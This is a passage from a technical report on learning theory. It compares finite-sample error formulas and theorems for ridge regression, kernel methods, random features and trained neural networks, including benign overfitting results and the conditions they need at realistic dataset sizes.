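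Without a penalty, the bounds on the relative errors are much larger, of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. The proof approximates the interpolator by ridge regression with a small penalty, equal to a fraction κ of λ*, which adds a relative error of order κ. But the error bound for positive penalties grows as κ shrinks, and in this setting it is about 1/(nκ^12.5) for the variance. The two errors are equal when κ is about n^(−1/13.5), and the slightly weaker rate n^(−1/14) absorbs the logarithms.

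Cheng and Montanari do not expect either exponent to be tight. With the current exponents, halving the guaranteed error for the bias would take about 270 million times as many samples.

The same paper also covers infinitely many features with a fixed distribution, which is outside the proportional regime. When the eigenvalues fall like a power of j and the penalty is of the same order as λ*, the relative error vanishes for the variance if the spectrum's largest effective rank grows more slowly than about n^1.32, and for the bias if it grows more slowly than about n^1.16. The first spectrum in the table has an effective rank of 100,000, which is n^1.67, so a family of spectra whose effective rank grew at that rate would exceed both limits.

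The theorem for the bias also requires Σ β_j²/s_j to be finite, which rules out targets with much signal in the weak directions. Cheng and Montanari regard this condition as an artefact of the proof. For the interpolator with such spectra, the guaranteed relative error of the variance is of order n^(−1/15). The corresponding bound for the bias is not useful, because its error term is larger than their upper bound on the bias itself.

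Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, approximate the whole distribution of the fitted coefficients instead of only the excess risk. They compare the ridge estimate β̂_λ with the estimate in the equivalent problem. Take any function g of the coefficient vector that changes by no more than the distance between two vectors. For normal features in the proportional regime, the probability that g(β̂_λ) differs from its average in the equivalent problem by more than ε, for any penalty from zero up to a fixed maximum, is at most

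Cn · exp(−nε⁴/C).

The error is therefore of order n^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and the same bound holds with or without a penalty. If g is proportional to the square root of the excess risk, this gives an additive error of the same order for the excess risk of the estimator fitted to a single dataset, with its own label noise. This rate improves on n^(−1/7), but only for normal features. The constant C again depends on bounds for p/n, the noise variance and the spectrum. The condition on the small eigenvalues is weaker, since only the average of 1/s_j has to stay bounded.

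The version for non-normal features is much weaker. The failure probability is at most about Cε^(−13)n^(−1/6), so for a fixed failure probability the error shrinks only like n^(−1/78). The theorem also excludes a small fraction of coefficient vectors β. The table lists the error rates in the proportional regime, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Result | Features | Penalty | Error for the variance | Error for the bias |
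|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastie and colleagues | independent after a linear transformation | none | additive, n^(−1/7) | additive, ‖β‖²n^(−1/7) |
| Cheng and Montanari | the same, with light tails | fixed and positive | relative, n^(−1) | relative, n^(−1/2) |
| Cheng and Montanari | the same, with light tails | none | relative, n^(−1/14) | relative, n^(−1/28) |
| Han and Xu | normal | any, including none | additive, n^(−1/4) for the whole excess risk | included on the left |

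### Kernel ridge regression

The value of a kernel at two inputs u and u′ is

K(u, u′) = Σ s_jψ_j(u)ψ_j(u′),

where the eigenfunctions ψ_j are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. Kernel ridge regression is therefore ridge regression on the features √s_j · ψ_j(u), and the formulas for bias and variance carry over. The product s_jβ_j² is the size of the target's component along ψ_j.

The proofs are harder to extend. For inputs on a sphere, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and those of high degree have heavy tails. As a result, t_i can vary a lot from sample to sample, but the derivation requires it to be nearly constant. Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not settle around a fixed value at any sample size.

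They solve the problem by splitting the features into the first m, which are low-degree polynomials in the standard examples, and the rest. The low-degree features must have moderate tails, and the counterpart of t_i may fluctuate by at most a factor φ more than it would for independent features. For the high-degree features, the n-by-n matrix of similarities between samples must be close to a multiple of the identity, so these features act as an extra ridge penalty, like the weak directions in the two-part spectrum. The high-degree part of the target acts as label noise and must not have very heavy tails.

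Under these assumptions, with probability close to 1, the relative difference between the test error and the formula is of order

φ/√n + √(n/r),

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the total penalty. Here r is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, plus nλ, divided by the largest of them. The integer m appears only in the proof and the error bound, so an analyst does not have to choose it to use the formula.

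For features with light tails, φ is 1, and the theorem covers every target with finite variance, including those that Cheng and Montanari's condition rules out. It also covers the interpolator if the tail of the spectrum is heavy enough. For the first spectrum in the table, splitting after the ten strong directions gives 1/√1000 + √(1000/100,000) = 0.13. But the theorem also requires log⁴n · √(n/r) to be at most one half, which at 1,000 samples would take about 20 billion weak directions instead of 100,000.

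The relative error in the general theorem is measured against the full test error, including σ². If the excess risk is 0.018σ², a 5 per cent error in the test error is larger than the excess risk. For light-tailed features, the proof also approximates the bias and the variance separately, each with a relative error of about n^(−1/2).

Misiakiewicz and Saeed check their assumptions for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. If ℓ is the whole number closest to log n/log d (and at least 1), the relative error is of order

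√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

again without logarithms. It is smallest, about d^(−1/2), when n is a whole power of d, and never worse than about d^(−1/4) for n of at least √d.

The formula uses n and d directly, so there is no need to choose a limit. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs of 50 coordinates, the limit in which n grows as d^1.77 implies that kernel ridge regression learns the linear part of the target completely and the quadratic part not at all. The formula gives a less extreme result. For a kernel with equal total weight on the constant, the linear features, the quadratic features and a large group of features of much higher degree, and with λ = 0, the excess risk is 0.8 per cent of the variance of the target's linear part, plus 57 per cent of that of its quadratic part, 119 per cent of that of its high-degree part, and 0.19σ². The third percentage exceeds 100 because the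 interpolator misses the high-degree part and also fits it as if it were noise.

### Generalised cross-validation

To use the formula, an analyst has to know the eigenvalues of the kernel and how the target is spread over the eigenfunctions. For most kernels and data distributions, nobody can calculate these. But the derivation of λ* suggests a way to estimate the test error without them. Each training miss is the corresponding held-out miss multiplied by λ/λ*, so

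training error ≈ (λ/λ*)² · test error.

The ratio λ/λ* can be estimated from the data. Ridge regression has fitted values S·y, where S = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹, and 1 − tr(S)/n is close to λ/λ*. Generalised cross-validation, which dates from the 1970s, estimates the test error by dividing the training error by (1 − tr(S)/n)². For the spectrum with 2,000 weak directions, λ = 0.1 and ‖β‖² = σ², the formulas give a training error of 0.35σ² and a ratio λ/λ* of 0.556. Dividing 0.35σ² by 0.556² gives 1.14σ², the test error.

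The training error and the ratio are both zero at λ = 0, but their quotient converges to n · yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y/(tr (XXᵀ)⁻¹)² as λ → 0. We can therefore also compute an estimate for the interpolator from the data, even though its training error is uninformative.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under the assumptions of their main theorem, the ratio of this estimate to the true test error is close to 1 for all penalties in a range at once. The relative error has the same form as in the main theorem, but with larger powers of the factor that depends on the spectrum. An analyst can therefore choose the penalty with the smallest estimate, and its test error will be within a small relative margin of the lowest in the range. The range includes λ = 0 if the tail of the spectrum is heavy enough, and otherwise has to start at a positive value.

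Han and Xu show that, for most coefficient vectors β, the penalty selected by generalised cross-validation nearly minimises the error in the coefficients and the error at the training inputs, as well as the prediction error. The same holds for k-fold cross-validation, which holds out each of k parts of the data in turn. This happens because all of these errors have their minimum near the same penalty, λ = σ²p/(n‖β‖²). In the running example with 1,000 samples, 5,000 independent features of equal variance and r² = σ², this penalty is 5. The formula then gives an excess risk of 0.905σ², compared with 1.05σ² for the interpolator and σ² for always predicting zero.

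The exceptions include some of the most favourable cases for overparameterised models. With 2,000 weak directions, all the signal in the ten strong ones and ‖β‖² = σ², the rule gives λ = 2.01 and an excess risk of 0.46σ², whereas a penalty of 0.1 gives 0.14σ². The theorem by Misiakiewicz and Saeed does not exclude such targets, so generalised cross-validation can find a good penalty for prediction when this rule fails.

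### Random features and the role of width

A random features model has p random features of the input, such as the outputs of a frozen first layer with p units, and fits their coefficients by ridge regression. As the width p goes to infinity, it becomes kernel ridge regression with a particular kernel, whose eigenvalues are the s_j below. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, give a formula for its excess risk at finite n and p. In the notation used here, their equations for two effective penalties, λ₁ and λ₂, simplify to

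n(1 − λ/λ₁) = p(1 − λ₁/λ₂) = Σ s_j/(s_j + λ₂).

The finite sample raises the penalty from λ to λ₁, and the finite width raises it again to λ₂. With infinite width, λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and the equations reduce to the one for λ*.

The effect of width is easiest to see without a penalty. For p above n, λ₂ is the same as λ* for the kernel, and the formula reduces to

excess risk = kernel excess risk + n/(p − n) · [σ² + λ* Σ s_jβ_j²/(s_j + λ*)].

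The sum in the brackets, multiplied by λ*, is the error that n random features would have with unlimited data. Both terms in the brackets contain the factor n/(p − n), which also appears in the limiting variance for independent features of equal variance. With 1,000 samples, a width of 5,000 adds 0.25σ² to the kernel's variance. Reducing this to 0.01σ² requires a width of 101,000.

For p below n, let A be the error that p random features would have with unlimited data. The excess risk is then (A + σ²) · n/(n − p) − σ², which is essentially the classical result for omitted features. Both expressions are infinite at p = n, and Defilippis and colleagues show that with a small penalty λ the formula peaks there at order λ^(−1/2).

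Their theorem shows that the formula approximates the excess risk, averaged over the label noise, with a relative error of at most about n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2) for typical spectra, with high probability over both the data and the random features. The bound requires a positive penalty and worsens rapidly as the penalty shrinks, so it does not prove the two expressions for λ = 0. They expect that a longer proof with slower rates could remove this restriction.

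The theorem also assumes that the eigenfunctions have light tails, both as functions of the input and as functions of the random weights. Many nonlinear networks do not satisfy this assumption. Defilippis and colleagues expect that splitting the features into low-degree and high-degree parts would extend the theorem to inputs and weights on a sphere, but they leave that to future work.

The formula also gives the width the model needs. Suppose s_j = j^(−α) and the target's component along the jth eigenfunction has size s_jβ_j² = j^(−1−2αr), so a larger r means a smoother target. Let p = n^q and λ = n^(−ℓ). The model then learns about n^h directions, where h is the smallest of ℓ/α, q and 1, the limits set by the penalty, the width and the sample size respectively. The variance is of order σ²n^(h−1), so learning more directions reduces the bias but increases the variance.

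For α = 2 and r = 1/2, the best possible excess risk is of order n^(−2/3). The model reaches this rate with λ = n^(−2/3) and about n^(1/3) features, which is 10 for 1,000 samples and 100 for a million, up to constants. An earlier guarantee by Rudi and Rosasco required n^(2/3) features, which is 100 and 10,000 for the same sample sizes. The main theorem covers the optimal penalty, so the rate holds for the true excess risk as well as for the formula.

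In this setting, the width needed for the best rate is less than n for all α and r, so with noisy labels and a well-chosen penalty the model does not need to be overparameterised. A larger width does not worsen the rate if the penalty stays at its best value. If the width is at least n and the penalty is at most about n^(−α), the formula gives an excess risk that levels off at a constant, which is tempered overfitting.

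For rough targets (r < 1/2), a model of exactly the right width also reaches the best rate with any smaller penalty, because the limited width itself regularises the model. Defilippis and colleagues relate their rates to the power laws that other researchers have measured for large neural networks as data and parameters grow. In their model, however, the features stay fixed during training.

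## Finite-sample theorems about trained neural networks

In all the models so far, the features stay fixed and training only chooses their coefficients. Gradient descent on a neural network also adjusts the weights that compute the features, so the training error is no longer a convex function of the weights and the fitted model has no closed-form expression. Finite-sample theorems handle this by assuming either that the network is so wide that its features barely change during training, or that the data are so simple that one can follow the weights step by step.

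### Very wide networks as kernel regression

Consider a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_jφ(w_jᵀx).

The activation function φ is nonlinear. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z). The signs a_j = ±1 stay fixed, and training adjusts the weight vectors w_j, which start at random values. If gradient descent on the squared error takes very small steps, the prediction at any input x changes at a rate proportional to

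Σ_i K(x, x_i)(y_i − f(x_i)), with K(x, x′) = xᵀx′ · (1/m) Σ_j φ′(w_jᵀx)φ′(w_jᵀx′).

Kernel regression trained by gradient descent follows the same rule with a fixed kernel K. In the network, K depends on the weights, so it changes during training.

As the width grows, K becomes less random and changes less during training. At the start, K is an average of m independent terms, so it lies within about 1/√m of a fixed limit. During training, each weight vector needs to move only about 1/√m, because m such movements, each multiplied by 1/√m, add up to a change of order 1 in the output. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width, and named the limit the neural tangent kernel. The results on kernel regression then apply to the network, including the unfavourable ones about interpolating noise in a fixed dimension.

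For a finite width, one has to bound the difference between the network and the kernel method. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, do this for fully connected networks with L hidden layers of width m and a smooth, bounded activation function. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions and the responses lie between −1 and 1. After T steps of size η, the mean squared difference between the two predictions is, with high probability and apart from logarithms, at most of order

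C^L · d(ηT)⁴/m,

where C depends on the activation function.

Kernel gradient descent reaches the best possible rate when stopped at the right time, so a network wide enough to keep this difference below the kernel's excess risk reaches the same rate. In the earlier case of eigenvalues s_j = 1/j² and smoothness r = 1/2, the best rate is n^(−2/3), and training has to run until ηT is about n^(2/3). The difference is then d·n^(8/3)/m, so the width m must be of order d·n^(10/3). For 1,000 samples, this is ten billion units per input dimension, with constants set to 1. A random features model with a frozen first layer reaches the same rate with about ten units. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random sample per step, raises the network's required width to d·n⁴.

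Earlier width requirements were often larger still. Zhou and colleagues list one for two-layer networks that is exponential in n. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites two classical widths for gradient descent to fit the training data, n⁷ and n⁶/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n kernel matrix and tends to zero as n grows.

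These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but there is good evidence that networks can fit the data without them. According to Li and colleagues, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent converges to a perfect fit if the number of parameters exceeds n². For the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 this is 2.5 billion parameters, yet the classifier mentioned at the start of the report fitted every picture with 1.6 million. For two-layer ReLU classifiers, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the required width to one that depends only logarithmically on n, provided that the kernel's features separate the two classes by a fixed margin.

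A network can also predict well without imitating the kernel. A narrower network may leave the kernel regime and learn features that suit the target, but the theorems above do not cover this case.

### Deep ReLU classifiers

Li and colleagues extend the margin approach to ReLU networks with L hidden layers, trained by full gradient descent on the logistic loss. Their assumption concerns the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start of training. Some direction of unit length in weight space must increase the output at a rate of at least ν for every training sample with label +1, and decrease it at that rate for every sample with label −1. With ηT of order n, the test loss averaged over the T steps is then, apart from logarithms, at most of order

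L⁶/(nν²).

The dependence on n and ν is the best possible. The bound grows only as a power of L, whereas earlier bounds of this form for deep networks grew exponentially with depth and required smooth activation functions. The power of L still makes the bound large, and with ten layers and a margin of 0.1 it does not fall to 1 until n reaches a hundred million.

The theorem requires a width of order n³dL¹⁶/ν⁸, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's comparison with earlier work lists only L¹⁶/ν⁸, which is the width for the training error result. The extra factor n³d comes from bounding the test error, which requires controlling the network at every input, not just at the training points. Li and colleagues leave open whether a width that grows only logarithmically with n would be enough for deep networks.

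Their experiment suggests that the width condition is an artefact of the proof. They trained two-layer networks of width 128 on inputs whose label depends on only two of the d coordinates, a problem for which 1/ν is of order d. The bound is then of order d²/n, and the measured test error was about 0.15d²/n. For d = 6 and n = 64, the theorem would require a width of about 2.6 trillion if 1/ν = d and the constants are 1.

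However, the experiment is a weak test of generalisation. At d = 6 there are only 64 possible inputs, and a random sample of 64 contains about 63 per cent of them, so the test error is largely an average over inputs the network has already seen.

### Gauss–Newton training

The Gauss–Newton method multiplies each gradient by the inverse of a matrix that approximates the curvature of the loss. It builds this matrix from the derivatives of the network's outputs and adds a multiple of the identity (the damping) to keep it invertible. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) analyses a version that uses random batches of B samples and keeps the weights within a bounded region around their starting values.

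The bound on training error holds even if the width does not grow with n. After k steps, with suitable step sizes, the average gap to the best weights in the region is at most of order (ρ log k)/k + 1/√m. Here ρ is the rank of the averaged covariance of the output derivatives, which is at most the number of parameters but can be very large in an overparameterised network.

For the test error, Cayci uses stability, which means that replacing one training sample changes the fitted model only slightly. If replacing any one sample changes the expected loss at every point by at most ε, the expected gap between test and training error is also at most ε. This holds only on average over training sets. For a fixed damping, the bound on the gap is of order

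√(Bk)/m^(1/4) + Bk/n + Bk/√m.

The middle term is the number of passes through the data. Heavier damping reduces it but adds a term of the order of the damping to the bound on training error. With the paper's general choice of step sizes, the two terms together are at least of order √(Bk/n), which reaches 1 after one pass. Since the responses are at most 1 in size, always predicting zero gives a squared loss of at most ½ in the paper's convention. The bound is therefore informative only if training stops well before one full pass, unless the hidden constants are small.

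The stability result also assumes that the n-by-n kernel matrix stays well conditioned throughout training. Cayci cites earlier work showing that this holds when the width is of order n² log n, no two inputs are collinear, and the weights stay close to their starting values.

### Fitting wrong labels with a two-layer network

None of the theorems in the last two subsections explains how a network can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that a network can do this outside the kernel regime. Their data form two clusters, one for each true label. The true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector in d dimensions and z is noise with roughly unit variance in every direction. An adversary may then corrupt a small constant fraction of the labels.

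The network has two layers and a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, an activation function whose slope is always positive. Its output weights stay fixed. Full gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from very small random weights and takes very small steps. For a failure probability δ and a large enough constant C, the main conditions are

n ≥ C log(1/δ), ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ), d ≥ C · max{n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)},

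and at most a fraction 1/C of wrong labels. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, long enough training then fits every label, including the wrong ones, while the test error is at most

(fraction of wrong labels) + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

The network can have any width, even a single unit. The model is overparameterised because each unit has d weights and d is much larger than n.

A calculation with a linear classifier shows where these conditions come from. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to w = Σ_i y_ix_i. At a new input x, the cluster means contribute about n‖μ‖² to wᵀx in the correct direction, if few labels are wrong. The noise vectors contribute a random amount of order √(nd). The prediction is reliable when n‖μ‖² is much larger than √(nd), or equivalently when n‖μ‖⁴ is much larger than d.

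At a training input with a wrong label, the sample's own term y_ix_i contributes about d towards the wrong label, and the other samples contribute about n‖μ‖² towards the true one. The classifier therefore fits the wrong label if d is much larger than n‖μ‖². It can do this and still classify new inputs correctly, because the term that fits a wrong label points along that sample's own noise vector, which is nearly perpendicular to almost any new input.

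A network trained for many steps is harder to analyse, because samples with a large loss have more influence on each step and mislabelled samples could dominate. Frei and colleagues rule this out by proving that the losses of all samples fall at about the same rate. The proof requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Two different noise vectors have an inner product of order √d, while each has a squared length of about d. The proof allows for all n inner products having the same sign, so n√d must be smaller than d, up to logarithmic factors. The resulting condition is that d is at least of order n² log n.

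In the linear calculation, the inner products have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is only about √(nd), and the classifier fits every label if d is large compared with n log n. The factor n² therefore seems to come from the proof technique, and Frei and colleagues do not prove a lower bound on d showing that it is necessary.

The condition on signal strength is different. Frei and colleagues quote a result by Giraud and Verzelen for normal clusters without label noise. It implies that the test error of any method is, in the worst case, at least

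c · exp(−c′ · min{‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d}),

so no training procedure can do without a strong enough signal.

For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the dimension d must be at least 76,000C. If C = 1 were large enough for the theorem to hold, d = 100,000 and ‖μ‖ = 10 would meet the conditions, and the test error would exceed the fraction of wrong labels by at most 0.0001. If C had to be 2, d = 100,000 would be too small. The theorem states only that some sufficiently large C exists.

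### Convolutional networks and the threshold for harmless overfitting

The theorem by Frei and colleagues gives only an upper bound on the test error, so it does not show when overfitting becomes harmful. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved both when overfitting is harmless and when it is harmful. Each of their inputs has two patches of d numbers, a crude model of an image in which only some parts matter. One patch is the signal, μ or −μ depending on the label. The other is Gaussian noise ξ, unrelated to the label, with standard deviation σ_ξ in each coordinate.

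The network has m filters for each class, applies the same filters to both patches, and sums the results. Its activation function is max(0, z)^q with q > 2. Gradient descent on the logistic loss can reach a small training error by learning the signal or by memorising the noise patches, but only the signal carries over to new inputs.

The outcome depends on whether a filter's response to the signal or to the noise grows faster early in training. A filter w responds to the signal with strength wᵀμ, which grows at a rate proportional to (wᵀμ)^(q−1)‖μ‖², since every sample contains the signal. Its response to one noise patch, wᵀξ, grows at a rate proportional to (wᵀξ)^(q−1)‖ξ‖²/n, because only one sample in n contains that patch. At the start, each response is proportional to the length of its patch, so the time to reach a fixed strength is proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q for the signal and n/‖ξ‖^q for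 the noise. The response to the signal reaches that strength first if n(‖μ‖/‖ξ‖)^q is above 1.

Cao and colleagues prove that this threshold is correct up to logarithmic factors, which leaves a narrow band around it unresolved. Above the threshold, training reaches any small loss ε, with test loss at most 6ε + exp(−n²). Below it, the training loss still falls to ε, but the test loss stays at a constant level. Both results hold with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

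This result requires an even stronger condition on the dimension. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is 10¹⁶ for ten filters per class and 1,000 samples. The model also has no label noise, so the training labels are always consistent with the signal and, as Frei and colleagues point out, a network can fit them without overfitting to wrong labels.

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, dealt with both limitations. They kept the two-patch data but flipped each label with a small constant probability, and they used the ordinary ReLU. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and takes small steps, up to a maximum of T* steps. The dimension must satisfy

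d ≥ C · max{n(‖μ‖²/σ_ξ²) log T*, n² log(nm/δ)(log T*)²},

and m and n must each be at least C times the logarithm of the other. The width can therefore be small, and it has no polynomial upper limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the training loss again falls below any chosen ε. If n‖μ‖⁴ is at least C₁σ_ξ⁴d, the test error is at most the flip probability plus exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ_ξ⁴d)). If n‖μ‖⁴ is at most C₃σ_ξ⁴d, the test error is at least the flip probability plus 0.1. The constants do not depend on the sizes, so within this model the signal condition is necessary and sufficient, apart from the gap between C₁ and C₃.

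The ReLU threshold matches the linear calculation and is much lower than the threshold for the power activation. For n = 100, d = 10¹⁰ and σ_ξ = 1, with constants set to 1, the ReLU network needs a signal of length 100, and the network with q = 3 needs about 21,500. With q > 2, the larger of the signal and noise responses grows ever faster while the other stays small. With ReLU, both grow steadily, so the network learns part of the signal even when the noise response grows faster. It then classifies a new input correctly if its response to the signal exceeds the filters' random response to an unfamiliar noise patch.

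### Fixed input dimension

These results on wrong labels need far more input dimensions than samples. In a fixed dimension, the obstacle is that a low-norm interpolator makes wrong predictions in a ball around each mislabelled point. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, overcome this by making the balls shrink quickly as n grows. They build on work by Haas and colleagues, who combined a smooth kernel with a narrow spike.

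In the November 2026 version, the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in d ≥ 2 dimensions, and the responses are at most 1 in absolute value, with any kind of noise. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, trains the weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network on the squared error.

The network's initialisation is unusual. A tiny share of the units, called global, start with ordinary Gaussian weights. The rest, called local, are each active only on a small cap around a random point of the sphere. The caps are so small that, with high probability, no local unit is active at more than one training point. The global units then behave like kernel ridge regression with a small penalty and estimate the true function. The local units fit the remaining error at each training point, and their corrections affect a share of the sphere that shrinks at least as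 fast as 1/n.

Park and colleagues prove that, for any ε and δ, a large enough sample keeps both the training error and the excess risk below ε at all late times, with probability at least 1 − δ. The weights also converge to an exact interpolator whose excess risk is below ε. If the true function is smooth enough to belong to the global kernel's function space, the training error and excess risk are both of order n^(−1/2).

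A width of order n⁸ + n^(6+8/(d−1)) is sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. In three dimensions this is n¹⁰, or 10³⁰ units for 1,000 samples. Much of this width may be an artefact of the proof, but the initialisation does require a very wide network, because with the paper's settings for n = 1,000 and d = 3, about one unit in 21 billion is global, and a network without global units cannot learn the true function away from the training points.

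The training time is of order n³, which is necessary for this design, up to logarithms. Park and colleagues prove that kernel gradient flow needs an expected time of at least order n/κ to fit a fixed share of the noise, where κ is the largest value of K(x, x). For an ordinary kernel, κ is constant and the bound is of order n. For the localised kernel, κ is of order 1/n², up to logarithms, because each input activates very few units, so the bound is of order n³. The times and widths needed with other starting points remain an open question.

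The paper's numerical illustration uses the limiting kernel method rather than a trained network. In three dimensions, the excess risk fell from 0.143σ² with 250 samples to 0.0055σ² with 4,000. The proof also keeps the network in the kernel regime, where weights barely move, so the local features come from the starting weights rather than from training. Park and colleagues leave open whether a network with ordinary starting weights, chosen without reference to n, can develop such features during training.

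### The conditions at the size of a real dataset

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The table shows what the theorems require at these sizes, with unspecified constants set to 1 and δ = 0.05. The row for Zhou and colleagues assumes that the target lies in the kernel's function space and assumes nothing about the spectrum. The other rows assume one hidden layer and a margin of 0.1 (Li and colleagues), ten filters per class (Cao and colleagues, Kou and colleagues) and a million training steps (Kou and colleagues).

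| Theorem | Condition | Value for n = 60,000, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, gradient descent | width at least d·n^2.5 | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Li and colleagues | width at least n³d/ν⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Cayci, test error | width at least n² log n | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Park and colleagues | width at least n⁸ log³n | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| Frei and colleagues | input dimension at least n² log(n/δ) | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kou and colleagues | input dimension at least n² log(nm/δ)(log T*)² | 1 × 10¹³ |
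| Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | input dimension at least m⁴n⁴ | 1 × 10²³ |

The condition of Frei and colleagues requires 64 million times as many input dimensions as MNIST's 784, or 4.6 million times as many without the logarithm. The theorem covers two classes, and if the data are restricted to two digits, about 12,000 images, the condition still requires about 2 million times as many dimensions. With 784 pixels per image, the condition allows at most 11 training images.

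A sharper proof would be of limited help, because even the condition that d exceed n fails here by a factor of 77, and a linear classifier with 784 weights cannot fit arbitrary labels on 60,000 pictures. A wide network can, but it relies on nonlinear features in a way that the near-perpendicular argument does not describe. The theorem comes much closer to applying to studies with few samples and many measurements. With 20,000 genes measured in 100 patients, the theorem's condition fails by a factor of only about four when C = 1, although gene measurements are strongly correlated and the theorem assumes uncorrelated noise.

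A researcher can widen a network to meet a condition on its width, but the data determine the input dimension. A width of 10¹⁰ or more is still infeasible, because two fully connected hidden layers of that width have 10²⁰ weights between them.

### Feature learning and transformers

The kernel-regime theorems cover deep networks and low-dimensional data, but they exclude feature learning. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat networks whose tangent kernel changes substantially. They follow the kernel K along the actual training run. For squared error and gradient flow, they prove that

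change in test predictions = A · (change in training predictions),

where the matrix A depends on the kernels at every moment of the run. The identity holds at any width and for any amount of change in the kernel. They also show that errors in some directions of the training outputs, those in which the run dissipated no loss, have no effect on any test prediction. Noise that ends up in these directions is harmless.

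In their experiment, the kernel drifted from its starting value by up to 4.8 times its initial size. The formula's estimates of the changes in test predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of 16.5 per cent.

Computing A requires the kernel between the training and test inputs throughout the run. The identity therefore describes a completed run exactly, but it does not give a bound in terms of n, d and the width that one could evaluate before training. A separate theorem shows that, over a training time T of stochastic gradient descent with batches of size b, signal changes the predictions by an amount proportional to T, while label noise changes them by at most the order of T/√n + √(ηT/b). This theorem also assumes that replacing two samples barely changes the gradient in the noise directions.

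Another approach to feature learning restricts the target function. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) covers targets built hierarchically from simpler functions. Its theory does not depend on the optimiser or the scale of the initial weights, so it complements wide-network results that depend on them. However, consistency is an asymptotic property and does not by itself give a finite-sample bound.

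For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the finite-sample results resemble the early ones for convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on deliberately perturbed images. Its proof uses a hidden dimension of at least the order of

max{s⁴, s^(−4)} · n²/ε²,

apart from logarithms, where s is the signal-to-noise ratio and ε the target training loss. At s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 100 million for 1,000 images, compared with about a thousand in standard vision transformers. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) concerns another simplified setting, in which a transformer learns from data generated by a teacher model of a known class.

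Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* that theoretical predictions for finite-size neural networks "remain elusive". This is still true for networks of practical size. None of the theorems above gives an informative bound, before training, for a network of ordinary width that starts from standard random weights and learns its features from more samples than input dimensions. A proof for noisy labels is further off, because the only result here for a fixed input dimension requires a specially designed initialisation and a network that stays close to it.

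## Simulations and real-data tests of the ridge predictions

The theorems about ridge regression give an explicit formula for the excess risk, unlike those about trained networks. Several groups have compared this formula with measured error at ordinary sample sizes, using simulated data and images.

### Simulated data

Hastie and colleagues plotted simulated risks for 200 samples against their limit curves, for ratios p/n on both sides of the interpolation threshold. They simulated features of equal variance with r² equal to σ² or 5σ², models that leave out relevant features, and features that are noisy observations of a few hidden variables. The points follow the curves. This is expected for equal variances because, with 400 parameters, the exact average of the variance part is 1.005σ², close to its limit of σ².

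A harder test used features from a random one-layer network, which have the same limiting risk as independent features. Each feature was a(|wᵀz| − b), where z is a vector of 100 normal inputs shared by all the features, w is a random weight vector specific to that feature, and a and b are fixed constants. The simulated risks were close to the limit even with 400 parameters, when the 100 inputs determine all 400 features.

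Cheng and Montanari simulated the minimum-norm interpolator on normal features with two kinds of spectrum, s_j = 1/j^α and s_j = 1/(j(1 + log j)^a). The true coefficients were 1 in the first 100 directions and 0 elsewhere. For each sample size they drew 20 datasets and plotted the median and the 10th to 90th percentile range. The formulas were more accurate than their theorem guarantees, and the error seemed to shrink relative to the risk. At 500 samples, with its constant set to 1, the theorem allows a relative error of 66 per cent for the variance and gives no useful guarantee for the bias.

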